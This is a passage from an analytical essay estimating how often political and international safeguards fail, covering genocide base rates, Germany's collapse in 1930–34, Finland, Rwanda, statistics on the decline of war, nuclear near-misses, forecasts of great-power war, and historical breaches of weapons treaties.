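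These explanations are compatible. Eswaran (2021), in *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, models atrocities as attempts to gain territory, with hostility between groups making the atrocities worse. In data from 1800 to 2020, he finds that religion, ethnicity and political ideology are all associated with atrocities, though this doesn't prove that any of the three was a cause.

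### Rates per country

A rate per country is a better measure of national breakdown. The Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics that the US government has funded since 1994, collects data on internal wars and regime collapses. In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003), the political scientist Barbara Harff used this data to examine 126 such crises that began between 1955 and 1997, and found that genocide or politicide began during 35 of them. Politicide is her term for a sustained attempt to destroy a group because of its political opposition, whereas the victims of genocide belong to an ethnic, religious or national group.

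In those 43 years there were, on average, roughly 130 countries with more than half a million people. Dividing by the country-years gives the first and third rates in this table:

| Event | Count | Rate per country-year | Chance of at least one in 50 years, average country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal war or regime collapse | 126 in 1955–1997 | 2.3% | 68% |
| New mass killing (Early Warning Project) | About 2 a year | 1.4% | 50% |
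| Genocide or politicide (Harff) | 35 in 1955–1997 | 0.6% | 27% |

The Early Warning Project's rate is higher than Harff's mostly because its definition is broader. Both counts include some killing by rebels, so the rate for governments alone is lower.

The 50-year figures would be misleading if applied to almost any particular country, because Burundi, Rwanda and Sudan each appear more than once on Harff's list and most countries never appear.

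Harff compared the 35 episodes that led to genocide or politicide with the 91 that did not. The risk was higher where the upheaval was more severe, the country had a past genocide, the rulers were autocrats or held an ideology that excluded part of the population, the elite came from an ethnic minority, or the country traded little. Her model classified 74% of the episodes correctly. Predicting "no genocide" every time would have been right for 72% of them but would have missed all 35 cases.

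About one upheaval in four therefore led to genocide or politicide. Such statistics can identify countries in danger, but they don't explain why the people who could have stopped the killers didn't.

### Germany, 1930–1934

Hitler came to power without a successful coup. Parliament was the first safeguard to fail. In March 1930, the last government with a majority in the Reichstag broke up in a dispute over unemployment insurance. President Hindenburg let the next chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, govern by emergency decree. When the Reichstag overturned a decree in July, Hindenburg dissolved parliament. In the September election, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107.

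The police were the next safeguard to weaken. In April 1932, the government banned the SA, the Nazis' private army, but a new chancellor, Franz von Papen, lifted the ban in June to win Nazi support. In July he deposed the elected government of Prussia, the state where about three-fifths of Germany's population lived. Prussia's police had been a major obstacle to the Nazis. A constitutional court criticised part of his action but left his officials in control.

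The Nazis won 37% of the vote that July and 33% in November, and never won a majority in a free election. Papen and other conservatives persuaded Hindenburg to make Hitler chancellor in January 1933. They expected to control him, since only three members of the new cabinet were Nazis. But one of them, Hermann Göring, took charge of the Prussian police and enrolled about 50,000 auxiliaries, most of them from the SA and other Nazi forces.

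After a fire in the Reichstag building on 27 February, Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended civil liberties and let the police hold people without trial. On 23 March, the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without the Reichstag's approval. The act needed a two-thirds majority. The police had arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, SA men filled the building, and the Catholic Centre Party voted in favour. Only the Social Democrats voted against it.

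By mid-July 1933 the Nazis were the only legal party, and the army was the last institution that could have removed Hitler by force. In June 1934, he ordered the murder of the SA's leaders and other rivals, including two generals. The army's commanders accepted the killings because they had feared the SA would replace them. When Hindenburg died in August, Hitler took over his powers, and every soldier swore a personal oath to Hitler.

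Anyone in 1930 who treated these safeguards as independent would have badly underestimated the danger. If parliament, the police, the courts and the army each had a 1 in 5 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all four failing would be 1 in 625. But in Germany, each failure made the next more likely. The February decree also disabled several safeguards at once (a common-cause failure) by silencing newspapers and opposition parties and putting prisoners beyond the courts' reach.

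### Finland, 1930–1932

Finland also had a violent far-right movement during the Depression, but its safeguards worked. Members of the Lapua Movement kidnapped and beat their opponents, and in 1930 they marched on Helsinki and pressed parliament to outlaw communist activity. Many conservatives sympathised with the movement, which helped Pehr Evind Svinhufvud win the presidency in 1931.

In February 1932, armed supporters of the movement gathered at Mäntsälä, north of the capital, and called for the government to resign. Svinhufvud ordered the arrest of the movement's leaders under an emergency law that had been passed to meet its demands for action against communists. The army stayed loyal. In a radio speech on 2 March, he promised that ordinary rebels who went home would not be punished, and the revolt ended within days. The authorities then banned the movement.

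Svinhufvud had an easier task than Hindenburg, because the Lapua Movement never had anything close to the Nazis' share of the vote. Still, both were conservative presidents with emergency powers, and they used them in opposite ways. Because these powers can stop a takeover or help one along, a planner can't tell how strong a country's safeguards are from its constitution alone.

### Rwanda, 1993–1994

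Rwanda had an outside safeguard as well as its own institutions. In August 1993, the government, whose leaders came from the Hutu majority, agreed to share power with the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a mostly Tutsi rebel army. The United Nations sent about 2,500 peacekeepers under a Canadian general, Roméo Dallaire, to oversee this. Extremists close to the government opposed the agreement and trained militias, and a new radio station spread hatred of the Tutsi. In October, Tutsi soldiers in neighbouring Burundi murdered its first Hutu president, and the extremists presented this as proof that no Tutsi could be trusted.

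On 11 January 1994, Dallaire warned UN headquarters that an informant had described hidden weapons and an order to register all Tutsi in the capital. The informant suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. Dallaire planned to seize the weapons, but headquarters told him that this went beyond his mandate and that he should take the information to President Juvénal Habyarimana, whose party ran the main militia.

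On 6 April 1994, attackers shot down the plane of Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana. By the end of the next day, soldiers had murdered the prime minister, the head of the constitutional court and other moderates who could have formed a lawful government. They also killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, and Belgium withdrew its troops. On 21 April, with massacres under way across much of the country, the UN Security Council voted to cut its peacekeeping force to 270. In May it voted to send 5,500 troops, but few arrived before the rebels won the war in July and ended the genocide. The killers had murdered at least 500,000 people, most of them Tutsi, and many estimates reach 800,000 or more.

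Jean-Baptiste Habyalimana, the prefect of Butare in the south, prevented most of the killing there for almost two weeks. The new government then dismissed him, and large massacres began within days.

In *Mapping threats from terrorists and tyrants*, Julia Ebner and Harvey Whitehouse (2026) try to explain why so many civilians took part. They call the president's assassination a spark that needed a "highly flammable environment", and suggest that many Hutus felt an attack on their group as an attack on themselves. Leaders' choices after the assassination also mattered. Burundi's new president died in the same plane, and its political and military leaders appealed for calm on the radio. Burundi's civil war continued, but no genocide on Rwanda's scale followed.

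It is less clear how many lives outsiders could have saved once the killing began. Dallaire argued that about 5,000 well-equipped troops could have stopped most of the killing. The political scientist Alan Kuperman estimated in 2001 that even a large American intervention would have saved only about 125,000 of some 500,000 Tutsi victims, because the killers worked faster than troops could arrive. Even if Kuperman is right, his argument doesn't apply to January, when Dallaire's troops were already there and the militias had not yet begun the genocide.

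### Malevolent leaders

Some researchers think it would help to identify dangerous people before they reach power. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, focus on four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism, or manipulating others for one's own ends
- narcissism, an inflated sense of one's own importance
- psychopathy, a lack of empathy and guilt
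- sadism, pleasure in other people's suffering

They argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao showed such traits, and that people with these traits may be more likely to seek and win power.

Althaus and Baumann concede that this is only a correlation and that political instability or extreme ideology may matter more. In support of their view, they note that others, including Mikhail Gorbachev in the Soviet Union and Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore, rose to power in autocratic systems and governed fairly well. But biographers who judge a dictator's character already know what he did, which makes it easy to find cruelty in his early life.

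Their main proposal is to develop tests that a clever liar can't cheat, perhaps with the help of former colleagues or brain scans. They warn that a government could misuse such tests to label its opponents psychopaths. Errors would also be common. Ebner and Whitehouse cite an estimate that about 3.5% of people in senior leadership have psychopathic traits, compared with 1% of the general population. If a test detected 90% of those who have the traits and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else, then among 1,000 leaders it would correctly flag about 32, most of whom would never kill anyone, and wrongly flag about 48.

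A test might not have stopped Hitler either. He had set out his racial hatred and support for violence in *Mein Kampf* (1925), years before Hindenburg appointed him chancellor. Althaus and Baumann reply that many people suspected the worst of such men but had no objective evidence that others would accept. People may have lacked such evidence about these men's personalities, but Papen and his allies knew what Hitler believed and thought they could use him anyway.

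Ebner and Whitehouse look for warning signs in what leaders say and write. Their project, which the British Academy published, builds on earlier work in which they compared terrorists' manifestos with texts by activists who never turned to violence. The terrorists tended to merge their identity with their group's, see an outside group as a mortal threat and approve of violence.

After interviewing 20 experts, researchers proposed three patterns among violent rulers. In their account, narcissists kill particular opponents to protect their own power, fanatics kill on a larger scale to defend their group, and leaders who combine the two should be the deadliest and the most likely to commit genocide. The pilot study covered 700,000 words from 20 authoritarian leaders, including Hitler, Stalin and Slobodan Milošević. It also included a control group who could have used systematic violence but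 used little or none, which is an advantage over studying only the worst dictators.

Ebner and Whitehouse report "initial support" for the three patterns, but they had not published full results by July 2025 and give no error rate for the method. Twenty leaders are too few for a reliable forecasting tool, because with so many possible features of language, some will separate killers from the rest by chance. A planned database of more than 120 leaders would be a better test, especially if it used only words the leaders produced before the killing began. Even then, the method would apply mainly to rulers who already face few constraints, since Ebner and Whitehouse chose their leaders on that basis.

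### Has the rate fallen?

The largest killings by governments are too rare to show a clear trend. Five governments since 1900 have clearly killed about a million or more people under their rule: the Ottoman Empire, the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany, Mao's China and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. The table compares when these campaigns began and, separately, when Harff's cases began. Its last column gives the chance of seeing so few in the later period if the risk had been the same every year.

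| Event | Earlier period | Later period | Chance of so few in the later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government kills about a million or more | 3 in 1900–1945 | 2 in 1946–2025 | 26% |
| Government kills about a million or more | 5 in 1900–1989 | 0 in 1990–2025 | 19% |
| Genocide or politicide (Harff) | 32 in 1955–1989 | 3 in 1990–1997 | 9% |

All three comparisons point to a fall, as Pinker would expect, but chance could explain any of them. Harff's cases give the strongest evidence, and the fall is larger per country because the number of countries grew. But only three of her cases (Bosnia, Burundi and Rwanda) began after 1989, and her data stop in 1997. Since then, Sudanese forces and militias have killed civilians in Darfur, the Islamic State has killed Yazidis in Iraq, and Myanmar's army has killed Rohingya. Smaller campaigns also remain common, according to the Early Warning Project's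 count.

Fewer mass killings would not necessarily mean fewer deaths, because one more government like Stalin's could kill more people than decades of progress against smaller massacres had saved. GiveWell estimates that the two world wars and the regimes of Stalin and Mao alone killed about 50 people per 100,000 per year, averaged over the twentieth century. That is comparable to the murder rate in the most violent countries today.

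Such governments may have become less likely. In the early 1940s, Hitler controlled most of Europe and Stalin ruled the Soviet Union. Today, Althaus and colleagues consider only three authoritarian states to be clearly under fanatical rule: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, which together have about 2% of the world's population. But measures of democracy have declined since about 2004, and an authoritarian ruler can become totalitarian more easily than an elected one because he already controls most of the state's institutions.

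The lull since 1990 may also depend on peace between the great powers. By a rough count that Althaus and colleagues cite, more than 70% of major revolutions between 1900 and 2010 happened during great-power conflicts or resulted directly from them. The Bolsheviks, for example, seized power in 1917 after three years of war had wrecked the Russian state. Another such war could therefore bring new mass killers to power. Planners who treat national and global breakdowns as independent will underestimate the chance of both occurring together.

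## Whether the absence of world war since 1945 shows better control

No world war has started in the 81 years since 1945. This is mild evidence that control has improved, because even a constant rate of two world wars a century would produce a gap this long about one time in five. The evidence that smaller wars have become rarer is much stronger.

### Three systems for preventing general war

After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Europe's great powers agreed to settle their disputes by consulting each other, an arrangement known as the Concert of Europe. It had no permanent organisation and relied on conferences and a shared fear of another long war. Britain and France fought Russia in the 1850s, and Prussia fought Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, but none of these wars drew in all the powers. A conference in London helped stop the Balkan wars of 1912–13 from spreading. When Britain's foreign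 secretary proposed another in July 1914, Germany refused, and a general war began within a week.

Members of the League of Nations, founded in 1920, promised to cut off trade with any state that went to war in breach of its covenant. But the League had no army, most of its decisions had to be unanimous, and the United States never joined.

In September 1931, Japanese officers blew up a stretch of railway in Manchuria and blamed the Chinese. Japan's army used the explosion as a pretext to occupy the region. The League's investigators reported a year later. When its assembly condemned the occupation in February 1933, Japan left the League and kept Manchuria.

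Italy invaded Ethiopia, a League member, in October 1935. About 50 states restricted trade with Italy but did not restrict oil, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Italy used poison gas, which it had promised not to do, and took the capital in May 1936. The League lifted its sanctions in July.

In March 1936, Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, which Germany had agreed by treaty to keep demilitarized. France had the stronger army but would not act without Britain, and Britain did not want to fight. The League's council declared that Germany had broken its treaties and took no further action.

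These failures were connected. Britain and France treated Italy leniently partly because they wanted its help against Germany, but the sanctions still alienated Italy, a guarantor of the Rhineland settlement. Each failure did more than local damage because it weakened the defences against the next. Counting three independent failures in five years would therefore exaggerate how often such a system fails.

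The United Nations can order sanctions or military action, but any of the five permanent members of its Security Council can veto them. The council could authorise the defence of South Korea in 1950 only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting it. In 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution against its own invasion of Ukraine. Something else must have kept the great powers from fighting each other. Nuclear deterrence is the usual explanation, although Mueller and Pinker doubt it.

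Several treaties that limited nuclear forces have ended. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. New START, by then the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. This is worrying but does not prove that deterrence is failing, since the superpowers avoided war for more than two decades before they agreed to any such limits.

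General war broke out after 99 years of the Concert of Europe and after almost 20 years of the League of Nations. The present system has lasted 81 years without one. Two failures in 200 years is a rate of 1% a year, with a 95% interval of 0.1% to 3.6%. Braumoeller (2019), in *Only the dead*, attributes periods of peace to international orders like the Concert and the postwar West rather than to the spread of humane values. If he is right, an average over several orders could be a poor guide to the risk while one of them is breaking up.

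### How surprising 81 quiet years are

Braumoeller counted about two systemic wars, his term for wars that engulf the international system, in each of the past five centuries, according to the Mershon Center. That is a rate of 2% a year, so 81 years should contain 1.62 such wars on average. The chance of none is e^(−1.62), or 20%. At this rate the peace would have to last 150 years, until 2095, before the chance fell to the 5% that statisticians usually require. The answer depends heavily on the assumed rate:

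| Average time between world wars | Chance of none in 81 years |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 4% |
| 50 years | 20% |
| 100 years | 44% |
| 200 years | 67% |

Chance could explain the absence of world war since 1945, but the rate of such wars may still have fallen. A peace this long is 3.4 times as likely if world wars now come once in 200 years on average as it is if they still come once in 50. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely should now be 77% confident in the lower one, while someone who began with only 10% confidence in it should now have 27%.

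### What the smaller wars show

World wars are too rare to settle the question, so statisticians have turned to smaller ones. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) tested whether the risk of a large war between states had changed, using the Correlates of War data, a widely used list of wars since the early nineteenth century. He counted a war as large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter (*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*). There were 19 such wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

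The rate therefore halved, but 62% of Clauset's simulated histories, in which the risk never changed, contained a period at least as long and quiet as 1940–2003. Clauset also calculated that the slower pace would have to continue for about 100 years after 2003 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Even if no large war had started after 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter.

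The 62% is high partly because the quiet period could fall anywhere in the simulated 181 years. A more direct test is to count only the wars that started after 1939. If all 24 large wars had been equally likely to start in any year, the chance of five or fewer starting in the last 64 years would be 10%. This is somewhat better evidence for a decline, but it looks stronger than it is because people chose 1940 as the dividing line after seeing that the Second World War had started just before it.

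Cirillo and Taleb studied two thousand years of conflicts and reached a conclusion similar to Clauset's. Conflicts that killed at least five million people were 93 years apart on average. At that rate, a 60-year period would pass without one about half the time. They concluded that the data neither support nor contradict a lasting change.

Braumoeller argued that the escalation process that produced the world wars is still in place. He told the Mershon Center that luck could explain any apparent decline in war. A review in Law & Liberty quotes his calculation that the long peace is only slightly less likely to have happened by chance than the two world wars. Pinker replied, in comments to National Geographic, that Braumoeller treats every use of force as if it carried a similar risk of escalation. Firing cruise missiles into Sudan, as the United States did in 1998, was much less likely to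 lead to a large war than invading Iraq in 2003. If governments now choose the safer kinds of force more often, the number of clashes could stay the same while the risk of a large war falls.

Other researchers have looked for a change point, a date after which the data fit a different pattern. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) studied 95 interstate wars from the same source as Clauset. They used the full range of war sizes, not only the largest wars, and found that 1950 was the most likely date for a fall in battle deaths. Hjort and Cunen's earlier analysis of the 51 biggest wars had pointed to 1965, according to PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*. Hjort told the University of Oslo research magazine Apollon that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

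The possible dates for the change span 30 years, so its cause is very uncertain. Nuclear weapons and the United Nations could explain a change in 1945, but a change in the 1960s or 1970s would need another explanation.

*Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) allowed for any number of changes in the pattern of battle deaths. The researchers tested the available methods on artificial data and found none reliable alone, so they put most trust in dates on which two versions of the methods agreed. In two sets of battle-death data, they found changes around 1910 and 1950, and possibly also in the 1830s and in 1994. On this evidence, 1910 to 1950 may have been an exceptionally violent period, and the decades since may be partly a return to normal. The nineteenth century also had long peaces between great powers, the last of which ended in 1914.

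The result can also depend on whether researchers adjust for population growth. In *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, Van Weezel (2020) used data on 570 wars between 1816 and 2007, including civil wars, to estimate the probability that war had declined. He tested each year as a possible turning point and averaged the results over wars of different sizes. With raw death tolls, the probability never rose above 37%. When he divided deaths by world population, it was above 66% for every turning point from 1940 onwards and highest for 1947. The average person's risk of dying in war has therefore probably fallen, but it is much less clear that wars have become smaller.

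Spagat and colleagues argue that the Correlates of War data hide a decline because they make the nineteenth century look too peaceful. The list of interstate wars mostly leaves out states that Britain and France did not recognise, so it contains no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913 and treats China as peaceful until 1884, although Britain had fought two Opium Wars there. The list also starts after the Napoleonic Wars.

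They used a newer database, Project Mars, which covers 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. The table compares the number of wars after 1950 with the number expected at the earlier rate.

| Soldiers killed in action | Wars, 1800–1950 | Expected, 1951–2011 | Actual, 1951–2011 | Chance of so few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 500 | 203 | 82 | 49 | Below 0.01% |
| More than 4,178 | 98 | 40 | 28 | 3% |
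| More than 100,000 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 62% |

Conventional wars clearly became less frequent, but the fall is not visible among the deadliest. Very large wars are so rare that a real fall could easily go unnoticed. Spagat and colleagues calculate that for wars above the median size, their test would miss a 30% decline more than half the time. The comparison also changes if it starts in 1900, because seven of the ten earlier wars with more than 100,000 killed began between 1900 and 1950. At that rate, about eight would be expected after 1950, twice the actual number.

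These findings could also change quickly. The decline in wars in the top quarter by size would become statistically insignificant if four such wars occurred within the 20 years after 2011. Spagat and colleagues think the war in Ukraine has almost certainly become large enough to count as one.

### Survivorship bias

The absence of world war since 1945 could also be misleading because of survivorship bias. If the worst wars left no survivors, anyone looking back would find that no such war had happened, however high the risk had been. This bias has little effect on estimates for wars like those of 1914 and 1939, which left most of humanity alive, but it could hide the risk of a much worse nuclear war.

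An example with 1,000 planets like ours shows how large the effect could be. If each has a world war every 50 years on average, then after 81 years 198 have had no war and 802 have had at least one. If half of those 802 have nobody left, 599 planets still have people, and 33% of these have had no war. With one war every 200 years and the same share of planets dying out, 833 still have people, and 80% of these have had no war. Among planets that still have people, 81 years without war is therefore only 2.4 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one, compared with 3.4 times among all 1,000 planets. If war always killed everyone, no surviving planet would have had a war, and the absence of war would give no reason to prefer either rate.

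Philosophers disagree about this calculation. Some argue that our survival is evidence for the lower rate, because 833 of the safer planets still have people and only 599 of the others do. Including this evidence restores the original figure of 3.4. Either way, the correction is probably small, because even a very large nuclear war would probably leave some survivors.

### Decisions close to nuclear use

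Leaders have sometimes seriously considered using nuclear weapons. During the Korean War, American commanders asked for atomic bombs after China intervened. In April 1951, President Truman gave the air force custody of nine of them and sent bombers to the Pacific. In May 1953, President Eisenhower's National Security Council agreed that if the United States had to expand the war, it would attack China and use atomic weapons. The two sides signed an armistice in July.

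During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy's military chiefs urged him to bomb the Soviet missile sites and then invade Cuba. They did not know that Soviet forces there had nearly 100 short-range nuclear weapons. Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, urged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead, and Khrushchev rejected Castro's advice.

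The third case is less certain because nobody outside the Russian government knows how seriously President Putin considered using a nuclear weapon. In autumn 2022, as Ukrainian troops advanced towards Kherson, American officials learned that Russian commanders had discussed using one. The officials reportedly feared that the chance of nuclear use could reach 50% if Russia's lines in the south collapsed. Russian forces withdrew from Kherson in November without a collapse.

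Three such occasions in 81 years is one every 27 years. The rate of nuclear use is then this rate multiplied by the chance that each occasion ends in use, which nobody can measure:

| Chance of use on each occasion | Chance that all three pass safely | Chance of nuclear use in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 97% | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 73% | 17% |
| 1 in 3 | 30% | 46% |
| 1 in 2 | 13% | 60% |

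Even if each occasion had carried a 1 in 3 chance of war, all of them would have passed without one nearly a third of the time, so the record can't rule out any of these values. Participants have disagreed just as widely. Kennedy put the chance of war over Cuba at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later wrote that the risk of nuclear escalation might have been as large as 1 in 100. Their estimates concern slightly different events, but they differ mostly over how far each side would have gone before backing down. Mueller disputes the same point when he compares a crisis to a ladder rather than an escalator.

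A longer list of near-failures doesn't necessarily imply a higher risk. Adding milder crises raises the count but lowers the average chance that a crisis ends in the use of nuclear weapons. Counting every minor scare while giving each one the odds of the Cuban missile crisis would overstate the risk.

A near-failure can also change later risk. Spagat and colleagues argue that the Korean War, which came close to nuclear war, helped make later wars more restrained. North Korea tried to take over the south, then the United States and its allies tried to take over the north. Both attempts ended in catastrophe, so leaders learned that overturning the status quo by force was dangerous. If so, the crises after 1953 were safer than Korea. But leaders who survive a crisis may also learn that threats work and take greater risks the next time.

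### Forecasts of another great war

Forecasters have to use judgement to weigh this evidence. Stephen Clare thought it at least 30% likely that the risk of great-power war has stayed the same, and at least 30% likely that it fell sharply after 1945. He has published two estimates of the chance of such a war this century, about 35% and about 45%. Over the 78 years that remained when he wrote, these work out to about 0.6% and 0.8% a year.

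Clare also gave a 10% chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War by 2100. Clauset's model gives a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths, which works out to about 36% over the same 78 years. The two estimates measure deaths differently, but much of the gap probably comes from Clare's view that the risk may have fallen.

In October 2024, Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, estimated the chance that various disasters would kill more than a million people within a single year during the following decade. Its summary table gives 23% for war of any kind and 12% for a third world war, but the text below the table gives 25% and 15%. The table seems to include one more forecast for each, because adding the lowest forecast in the table's range (18% for war and 5% for a world war) to those behind the text's figures produces the table's figures.

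Individual forecasts for war ranged from 18% to 40%. Several forecasters saw a conflict between China and Taiwan as the main danger. One started from the two world wars of the past century, and another used death rates since 1400 to get 21.5%. The forecaster with the highest estimate saw a 40% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years, and put the chance of war at about 60% if it arrived and 25% if it didn't, for a weighted average of 39%.

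Over ten years, Clare's rates imply a 5% to 7% chance of a direct war between great powers, and Braumoeller's historical rate implies an 18% chance of a systemic war. Samotsvety's 12% for a world war falls between them. It is higher than Clare's figure even though Samotsvety's definition requires a million deaths in a year and Clare's does not. The forecasters may have expected unusual danger over Taiwan in the coming decade. If so, it would be a mistake to apply their 12% to later decades.

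## How often states have broken weapons bans, and how long it took to find out

Since 1970, states have secretly broken the main treaties against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons about twice a decade, counting only the cases that later became known. The typical breach lasted seven years before outsiders had firm evidence of it.

### The known cases

The table dates each breach from the year the state first broke a rule that bound it, and its exposure from the year outsiders first had firm evidence, even if they kept that evidence secret. Several of the starting years are approximate.

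| Rule | State and breach | Began | Exposed | Delay in years | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration, 1899 | Germany, then others: gas in the First World War | 1915 | 1915 | 0 | Use in war |
| Treaty of Versailles, 1919 | Germany: secret rearmament | 1922 | 1926 | 4 | Newspaper |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Italy: gas in Ethiopia | 1935 | 1935 | 0 | Use in war |
| Geneva Protocol | Iraq: gas against Iran | 1983 | 1984 | 1 | Use in war |
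| Geneva Protocol | Syria: sarin | 2013 | 2013 | 0 | Use in war |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Iraq: secret uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Inspection |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Libya: secret nuclear work | 1983 | 2003 | 20 | Intelligence |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Iran: secret uranium enrichment | 1985 | 2002 | 17 | Exiled opponents |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Romania: secret plutonium experiment | 1985 | 1992 | 7 | New government |
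| Non-Proliferation Treaty | North Korea: hidden plutonium | 1989 | 1992 | 3 | Inspection |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Syria: undeclared reactor | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Intelligence |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Soviet Union: weapons programme | 1975 | 1989 | 14 | Defector |
| Biological Weapons Convention | South Africa: weapons programme | 1981 | 1994 | 13 | Intelligence |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Iraq: hidden remains of its programme | 1991 | 1995 | 4 | Inspection, then a defector |
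| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Libya: hidden mustard gas shells | 2004 | 2011 | 7 | New government |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Syria: hidden stocks | 2013 | 2017 | 4 | Use in war |

Some of these breaches are debatable. The Hague declaration banned only projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread gas. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops released chlorine from cylinders, so Germany could claim it had kept to the wording. Both sides later fired gas shells, and gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the war. The table leaves out Japan's use of gas in China and Egypt's in Yemen, because lawyers dispute whether the treaties covered those wars.

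The table counts only treaty violations, so it misses some dangerous programmes in states that never joined the relevant treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan are not parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members (WFUNA, *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide*, 2025).

Four of the 16 breaches were gas attacks in war, which became known within about a year. The other 12 were secret programmes or stocks, which took 3 to 20 years to become known, with a median of 7. Inspectors were the first to discover only three of these. Two of the three were in Iraq, which had to let inspectors in after it lost the Gulf War of 1991. Before the war, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site but missed the weapons work because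 they checked only what Iraq had declared. Ordinary inspections caught only one state, North Korea, where samples taken in 1992 showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted.

Exposing a breach also did not always end it. Allied inspectors worked in Germany after 1919, so the German army developed aircraft and tanks in the Soviet Union. The Manchester Guardian revealed part of this in December 1926, but the Allies withdrew their inspectors within two months. Hitler announced the new air force himself in 1935.

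### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then expanded its programme into the largest in history. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian maker of medicines but served the military. According to the Federation of American Scientists, 1,000 to 2,000 of Biopreparat's scientists were experts on deadly pathogens. By some estimates, the whole programme employed about 60,000 people.

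Managers in the Soviet biological weapons programme told most employees only what they needed to know. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, later said that for a long time he didn't realise his work broke the Biological Weapons Convention, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001).

In April 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak and asked for an explanation, but they could not prove there had been a leak, and some American scientists found the meat explanation plausible. The secret police seized hospital records, but two local pathologists hid tissue samples, which later showed that the victims had inhaled the anthrax. In the early 1990s, American and Russian researchers mapped the victims' locations on 2 April 1979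 and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

Pasechnik gave the first firm evidence of the wider programme when he defected to Britain in October 1989. He described an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. The two governments protested in May 1990 but kept the protest private, partly to avoid weakening the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

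Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior Biopreparat official, took the draft reply to the Soviet foreign ministry. According to a presentation at the University of Maryland (2013), a deputy foreign minister said he knew that "none of what is written here is true". The government sent the denial anyway. Alibekov defected in 1992 and described the work on smallpox and other diseases in more detail. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted that year that the programme had existed.

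Outsiders therefore had a serious clue 4 years after the convention took effect, firm evidence after 14 years and an admission after 17. Zilinskas writes that many people outside the security world learned of the programme even later, in 1994, when a British newspaper first named Pasechnik and told his story.

Without inspections, each side could also suspect the other of cheating. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes research by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. They think an American deception campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the United States had kept its own programme. They call the current situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory" because outsiders don't know what has happened at three Russian military sites since 1992.

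Even a ban without inspectors may slow a programme by forcing it into secrecy. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, discussed in Eukaryote Writes Blog's *Book review*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy stops scientists at different sites from sharing practical knowledge and makes it easier for managers to invent results. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) lists six states with biological weapons programmes in 1950 and three in 1985. But four of the six had stopped before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, so the convention can't have caused the whole decline.

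### A. Q. Khan's nuclear supply network

Libya, Iran and North Korea all bought nuclear technology from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the early 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to a European uranium enrichment company. He took home stolen designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and went on to lead the enrichment work for Pakistan's bomb. In the 1980s, having learned how to buy enrichment technology, he began to sell it.

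Iran was a customer of A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network from 1987, North Korea in the 1990s and Libya from 1997. Khan's associates also offered to help Iraq in 1990, but Iraqi officials suspected a trap. Inspectors found a record of the offer five years later.

Khan's partner B. S. A. Tahir ran much of the business from Dubai. Engineers and middlemen in Switzerland, Germany, Turkey and South Africa arranged supplies. A factory in Malaysia made parts, and its managers said they believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Because the orders crossed so many borders, export control officials in any one country saw only a small part of the business.

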